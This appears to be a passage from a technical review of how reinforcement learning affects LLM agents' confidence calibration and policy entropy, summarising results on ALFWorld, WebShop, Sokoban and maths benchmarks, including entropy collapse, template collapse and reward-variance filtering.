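Most of the improvement came from recognising hard tasks earlier. When Hathidara made the untrained agent always choose its most probable output, its stated confidence was exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks tested. After training, its first stated confidence ranked tasks better than chance, before it had seen the result of any action.

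The untrained agent already ranked tasks well once it had received some feedback, with a between-task AUROC of 0.825 over the first three steps. Only one of the four trained versions improved significantly on this. Training didn't make confidence more useful for choosing which tasks to attempt. If the agent had attempted only the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence, its success rate would have been 36.2% before training and between 34.9% and 36.2% after it. However, confidence became more useful for selecting individual steps. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful runs rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

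None of the four versions became detectably better at recognising a failing attempt. Some within-task values in the table are higher after training, but they cover different sets of tasks, because a task counts only if the agent both succeeded and failed at it. On tasks that met this condition both before and after training, within-task AUROC fell by 0.026 to 0.092, though these comparisons cover only 7 to 13 tasks and none of the changes was significant. The upper ends of the four intervals were all close to +0.06, so a large improvement is unlikely.

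One possible reason is that the agent largely ignores the results of its actions. Chen and Chen replaced the feedback after successful actions with a message that nothing had happened. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.01 on a scale from 0 (the agent ignored the change) to 1 (it followed the change fully). They measured the agent's actions, not its confidence, but an agent that overlooks a failed action has little basis for lowering its confidence in the attempt.

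Results were more positive in TextWorld. Under one of the calibration rewards, the success rate rose from 14.6% to 26.2%, and within-task AUROC in the first three steps rose by 0.070 on the tasks that could be compared. But the average AUROC over all suitable tasks was only 0.506 after training, close to chance, and the control version reached 0.517. Hathidara therefore does not attribute the gain to the calibration reward alone. In live WebShop runs, the agent succeeded less than 2% of the time, so only two or three tasks had both successes and failures.

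Each live result comes from a single training run, so differences between the four rewards may be due to chance. The larger Qwen2.5-14B succeeded in 36.9% of its ALFWorld runs before training. Its pooled AUROC rose from 0.697 to 0.729, but this gain was not significant.

### Foresight in stronger agents

Failures may be even harder to foresee in stronger agents. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared 17 models on tasks from ten domains and found a correlation of −0.66 between a model's strength and how well its failures could be predicted within tasks. Their predictor had a within-task AUROC of 0.832 for the weakest model but only 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The models also differed in other ways, so capability may not be the cause.

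Predictions also improve as a run goes on. In coding runs of at least ten turns by Llama 3 models, within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in five reasoning models answering maths and science questions. Token probabilities early in a response indicated how hard the question was. Their signal about whether that particular response was right was weaker and appeared mostly near the end.

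*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.95 for confidence that models stated after finishing ALFWorld and WebShop runs. A high AUROC at the end of a run can be weak evidence of foresight. Here, the record of the run already showed whether it had failed, so the models did not need to predict the outcome.

Recognising hard tasks is still useful for deciding where to use computing power. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded attempts by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at 500 coding tasks with a limit of 2 million tokens. Taking the tasks in order solved 53, while choosing them by their estimated chance of success and known average token use solved 162. They also tested stopping runs that seemed likely to fail, using another model, Laguna-XS.2, and found that it did not help. They estimated that a monitor would need a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93 after five turns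 for stopping runs to help, but the early monitors they tested reached 0.50 to 0.55.

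## Entropy during reinforcement learning of agents

Token entropy fell sharply when Hathidara trained an agent on recorded ALFWorld runs. Drops like this are common in reinforcement learning. Practitioners usually log entropy throughout training because they worry about entropy collapse, in which a model becomes so predictable that it stops trying anything new.

Entropy drops because each update raises the probability of actions that earned more reward than average, and the agent samples probable actions more often, so those actions also get more of the updates. Suppose an agent chooses A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. The model computes these probabilities from scores called logits. Adding 0.5 to A's logit raises A's probability to 0.87 and lowers the entropy to 0.56 bits, while adding 0.5 to B's logit raises the entropy to 0.87 bits.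 But even if A and B are equally good, A gets four times as many chances to earn a reward. Once B's probability is close to zero, the agent can no longer find out whether B is better, much like the agents that settled on one arm too early in the bandit tasks.

For a small change $\Delta z$ in the logits, the change in entropy is approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\bigl(\log_2 \pi(a),\, \Delta z(a)\bigr).$$

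Entropy therefore falls when an update favours outputs that were already probable. For A's update, the formula gives a drop of 0.16 bits, which matches the example. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (November 2026), Yu, Li and Wu tested the formula on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters that they had trained on maths problems. It correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of 44 intervals between saved versions of the models.

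*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* showed in November 2025 that rewarded outputs cause most of the drop in entropy. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on its responses that scored average or better resulted in a token entropy of 0.015, close to the 0.018 of ordinary GRPO. Training only on responses that scored average or worse resulted in 0.88.

### Tokens, reasoning texts and actions

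Papers use "policy entropy" for at least three quantities. The first is token entropy, which most training programs log. The second is action entropy, which the earlier sections call policy entropy. The third is the entropy of the reasoning text, which measures how much the whole text varies between attempts at the same prompt.

Even action entropy depends on how researchers calculate it. *When Instinct Guides and Insight Grounds* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) averages the token entropy over the words of the action. Suppose an agent is equally likely to write "go to shelf 1" and "go to shelf 2", and each word or number is one token. The first three tokens are certain and the last has an entropy of 1 bit, so the average is 0.25 bits, although the entropy of the choice is 1 bit.

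Zhang and Zhang trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on ALFWorld and WebShop, with and without reasoning before each action. Action entropy was lower when the model reasoned first, an effect they call exploration contraction. In 9 of 12 comparisons across three reinforcement learning algorithms, the agent did better without reasoning. With GRPO, the larger model's success rate in ALFWorld was 77.6% with reasoning and 86.8% without. But reasoning helped models that had no reinforcement learning on these tasks. GPT-4o, for example, succeeded in 45.0% of ALFWorld tasks with reasoning and 22.7% without.

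Action entropy measured after reasoning can fall even when the agent's behaviour varies as much as before. Suppose that, in a given state, an agent reasons its way to LEFT in half of its attempts and to RIGHT in the other half. The action entropy is zero after any one piece of reasoning, but 1 bit across attempts. Part of the drop may therefore be the same effect that pushes the probability of a decision token towards 1.

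The training results are better evidence that exploration was too narrow. In a first stage of training, Zhang and Zhang had the agent write its action before its reasoning and raised the temperature for the tokens that decide the action. They then restored the usual order. The smaller model's success rate in ALFWorld was 83%, compared with 73% under ordinary GRPO, and the larger model's was 86%, compared with 78%. Raising the temperature for all of the smaller model's text gave only 75%, probably because it varied the reasoning more than the actions. Zhang and Zhang report no measure of spread over repeated training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

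### When entropy rises

Entropy can also rise during agent training. In *EPO*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO on ScienceWorld, a text environment for science experiments. Its tasks can take more than 30 turns and give a reward only at the end. PPO, unlike the newer GRPO, usually trains a second model to estimate the expected reward. During the first 40 training steps, entropy in the early turns of each run grew quickly while reward stayed flat. From steps 40 to 120, entropy in the late turns was high and unstable, and reward reached a plateau.

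Xu and colleagues explain this as a cascade in which an erratic early turn leads to an unfamiliar situation, which makes later turns more uncertain, and a single reward at the end cannot show which turn went wrong. Their abstract describes the first phase as premature convergence on low-entropy strategies, but their curves show entropy growing.

Their method, EPO, still rewards entropy but penalises tokens whose entropy is too far above or below the average over all earlier training steps. It raised PPO's average success rate on familiar types of ScienceWorld task by 152%. In ALFWorld, it improved GRPO's success rate with Qwen2.5-3B by 19.8%. Without the penalty, success in ScienceWorld levelled off at 50% to 60%, compared with 80% to 100% for the full method, so keeping entropy within a range was more effective than only rewarding it.

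Li, Im and Li (May 2026) found in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* that entropy can rise and fall repeatedly. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models on ALFWorld and WebShop. Entropy fell at first, while the share of valid actions rose quickly, because the models were learning the required format for commands. This early drop shows that an agent can write commands the environment accepts, which is a small part of doing the task well.

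Entropy then rose sharply. Li and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between successful and failed runs, which use the same commands and much of the same wording. When training makes a failed run less likely, it also makes similar successful runs less likely. The model's choices then spread out until its runs differ enough for training to separate successes from failures. Entropy then falls, and the cycle starts again. During the high-entropy phases, the agents repeated sentences more often and selected product options that were not on the page, so the high entropy was a sign of deterioration rather than useful exploration.

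### Varied reasoning that ignores the task

Entropy can also stay steady while an agent's reasoning gets worse. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, April 2026) describes this as template collapse. The agent still writes varied reasoning for each task, but that reasoning no longer depends on the task.

Let $X$ be everything the model has in front of it before it reasons, and $Z$ its reasoning text. The entropy of the reasoning over all prompts splits into two parts, just as pooled entropy did in the poker example:

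$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z\mid X).$$

The conditional entropy $H(Z\mid X)$ measures how much the reasoning varies between attempts at the same prompt. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the reasoning reveals about which prompt the model was given. Each can be high or low, which gives four regimes.

Suppose an agent sees two mazes equally often and can write four reasoning texts, A to D. Where the table lists two texts, the agent writes each with probability 1/2. All values are in bits.

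| Regime | Maze 1 | Maze 2 | $H(Z)$ | $H(Z\mid X)$ | $I(X;Z)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse reasoning | A or B | C or D | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Template collapse | A or B | A or B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Compressed reasoning | A | C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Low-entropy collapse | A | A | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The entropy for each prompt, $H(Z\mid X)$, is 1 bit for both diverse reasoning and template collapse, so a trainer who logs only this value can't distinguish them. If the trainer pools the prompts and measures $H(Z)$ instead, template collapse looks the same as compressed reasoning, since both give 1 bit.

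Template collapse affects only the reasoning. The model can still read the maze when it chooses its action, so in principle it could write the same general remarks every time and still move correctly, but experiments are needed to show whether it does.

### Matching each text to its prompt

Wang and colleagues cannot calculate the mutual information exactly, because there are too many possible texts. Instead, they take a batch of prompts and the reasoning texts that the model wrote for them, and compute the probability of every text under every prompt. They then match each text to the prompt under which it is most probable, and count the match as correct if the model wrote the text for that prompt. If the reasoning does not depend on the prompt, the share of correct matches falls to chance, which is $1/P$ for $P$ prompts, or 1.56% for 64.

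The researchers also use a continuous measure of how much information a text provides about its prompt. Suppose a text has a probability of 0.08 under its own prompt and 0.02 under the only other prompt. The average is 0.05, so the text provides $\log_2(0.08/0.05) = 0.68$ bits. If both probabilities were 0.05, it would provide none. The researchers divide by the length of the text and rescale the result, so their published values are not in bits.

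The test measures whether the reasoning is specific to the prompt, not whether it is useful. An agent that began by copying out the maze would match perfectly even if the rest of its reasoning were useless.

In training runs with Qwen2.5-3B, the matching score dropped before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. The researchers then compared runs with different settings for the entropy bonus, the penalty for moving away from the original model, and the filter that selects prompts. The best mutual-information measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success, while the entropy measures had correlations between −0.14 and −0.11.

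Correlations this close to zero are better evidence that entropy was uninformative than that it was misleading, which is what Wang and colleagues conclude. The +0.39 correlation is only moderate, and some of it may come from the filter, which tended to raise both mutual information and success. A trainer could therefore use the matching score as a warning, but would still need to measure success directly.

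### Low reward variance and filtering

The proposed cause of template collapse is a lack of variation in reward. If all 16 attempts at a puzzle fail, GRPO has no better attempt to reinforce, so the reward doesn't change the model, but the entropy bonus and the penalty for moving away from the original model still do. These terms are the same for every prompt, and Wang and colleagues argue that they gradually erase the differences between the model's responses to different prompts.

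To test this, they ranked prompts by the variance of their rewards and trained Qwen2.5-3B on one quarter at a time. The task was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them.

| Prompts used for training | Success | Mutual-information measure | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward variance | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
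| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest reward variance | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

Success was about twice as high with the top two quarters as with the bottom two. Entropy was almost as high in the last row as in the first, so measuring it would not have revealed the difference.

Wang and colleagues then filtered the prompts before every update. They ranked the prompts by reward variance and selected from the top until the selected prompts accounted for 90% of the total variance. If four prompts had variances of 6, 3, 0.9 and 0.1, the filter would keep the first two.

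With PPO and Qwen2.5-3B, the filter raised the best success rate from 12.9% to 28.9% in Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% in FrozenLake, where the agent crosses slippery ice. Success on two sets of maths problems was already above 92% and hardly changed. Across all the algorithms and models (most of the models had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters), the filter improved 30 of 40 results, lowered 8 and left 2 unchanged. It also shortened each training step by 26% to 41% in one test, because fewer prompts went into the update.

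The filter works only if differences in reward reflect differences in what the agent did. When the researchers made almost every move on the ice random, the filter lost its advantage, because a lucky slide could earn the same reward as a good decision.

Training can improve an agent even while its reasoning becomes less specific to the task, which complicates the role of mutual information. When Wang and colleagues kept all the prompts but used only the attempts with the highest and lowest rewards, success in Sokoban rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, but the mutual-information measure fell from 0.83 to 0.20. Filtering by prompt raised success to 23.6% and the mutual-information measure to 1.80.

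### Entropy loss and overconfidence

A model that has lost entropy may also have become overconfident. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* tests this most directly, though on reasoning tasks rather than on agents acting in an environment. It trains Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems using GRPO with an added term that rewards either high or low entropy, then compares the average log probability of the tokens in correct and incorrect responses.

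Ordinary GRPO raised the probabilities of both kinds of response and narrowed the gap between them. Rewarding low entropy strengthened both effects, and rewarding high entropy weakened them.

The rise in probability is almost inevitable when entropy falls, since the average log probability of tokens sampled at a temperature of 1 is the negative of the token entropy. The narrower gap is more informative, because it means that the probabilities had become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The researchers did not calculate ECE.

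They also found that the correlation between entropy and performance depended on the benchmark. The table gives rank correlations for the average score over 64 attempts and for the share of problems solved at least once in those attempts.

| Benchmark | Average score | At least one success |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| MATH500 (maths) | 0.09 | 0.46 |
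| AMC 2023 (maths) | −0.13 | 0.59 |
| Minerva (maths) | −0.15 | 0.57 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | −0.89 | −0.19 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 0.63 | −0.32 |

Entropy had no consistent relationship with the average score. Holding entropy near its starting level gave an average of 45.4% on the maths benchmarks with an entropy of 0.31, while ordinary GRPO averaged 45.0% with an entropy of 0.018. But on all five benchmarks, higher entropy went with a better chance of solving a problem at least once, presumably because varied attempts cover more approaches.

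Yu and colleagues' experiments fit this pattern. One of their six training methods drove entropy almost to zero. The 7-billion-parameter model's single-attempt accuracy on MATH500 still rose from 36.0% before training to 71.0% after. But the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 94.8% to 89.6%.

Their results also support the link with calibration. In all 12 trained models they tested, token entropy was higher for failed responses than for successful responses to the same questions. The difference was significant in 10 models, but not in the two whose entropy had fallen almost to zero. Each model had only one training run, and the questions were again maths problems.

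Ma and colleagues, who found that GRPO made Qwen3-8B more overconfident, offered a theoretical explanation in March 2026. They argue that without an entropy bonus, the policy with the highest expected accuracy puts all its probability on one correct trajectory. This is too strong if several trajectories are correct, because a policy could divide its probability among them and be right just as often. But it would earn no extra reward for keeping the alternatives. Ma and colleagues add that the resulting certainty carries over to similar problems, so the model can be just as certain where it is wrong.

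The link between entropy loss and miscalibration does not hold for every source of confidence. In Hathidara's experiment with recorded ALFWorld runs, token entropy predicted success less well as it fell, but stated confidence, which the training rewarded for accuracy, predicted it better. Few other results come from agent tasks, so there is still little evidence that entropy loss causes miscalibration in agents.

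### Reading an entropy curve

A falling entropy curve shows that the model's tokens have become more predictable on average. One possible reason is that the agent succeeds more often. Suppose token entropy is 0.2 in successful runs and 0.4 in failed ones. If the success rate rises from 25% to 75%, the average falls from 0.35 to 0.25, although neither kind of run has become more predictable. Plotting entropy separately for successful and failed runs, as Yu and colleagues recommend, would reveal this.

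A trainer can also check whether reward is still rising as entropy falls. *What Broke & Why*, a 2026 collection of lessons from training, describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as it stopped exploring. An agent that had learned its task could show the same fall. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents, therefore diagnoses collapse only when entropy keeps falling and reward has stopped rising. It then restores the agent's last version from before the collapse and resumes training with a larger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. The diagnosis can still be wrong, because an agent that has reached the highest reward it can get shows the same pattern.

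A stable curve supports even weaker conclusions. It rules out a collapse in average token entropy, but the agent may have settled on one action that it justifies in many ways, or its reasoning may have stopped depending on the task. When an agent trains on several tasks, a stable average can also hide a fall in one task and a rise in another. *Entropy Pacing Policy Optimization for Multi-Task Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the entropy curves of different tasks often cross during training. A trainer can test whether an agent still explores by sampling its actions from the same fixed states at intervals during training and checking which actions lead to success.
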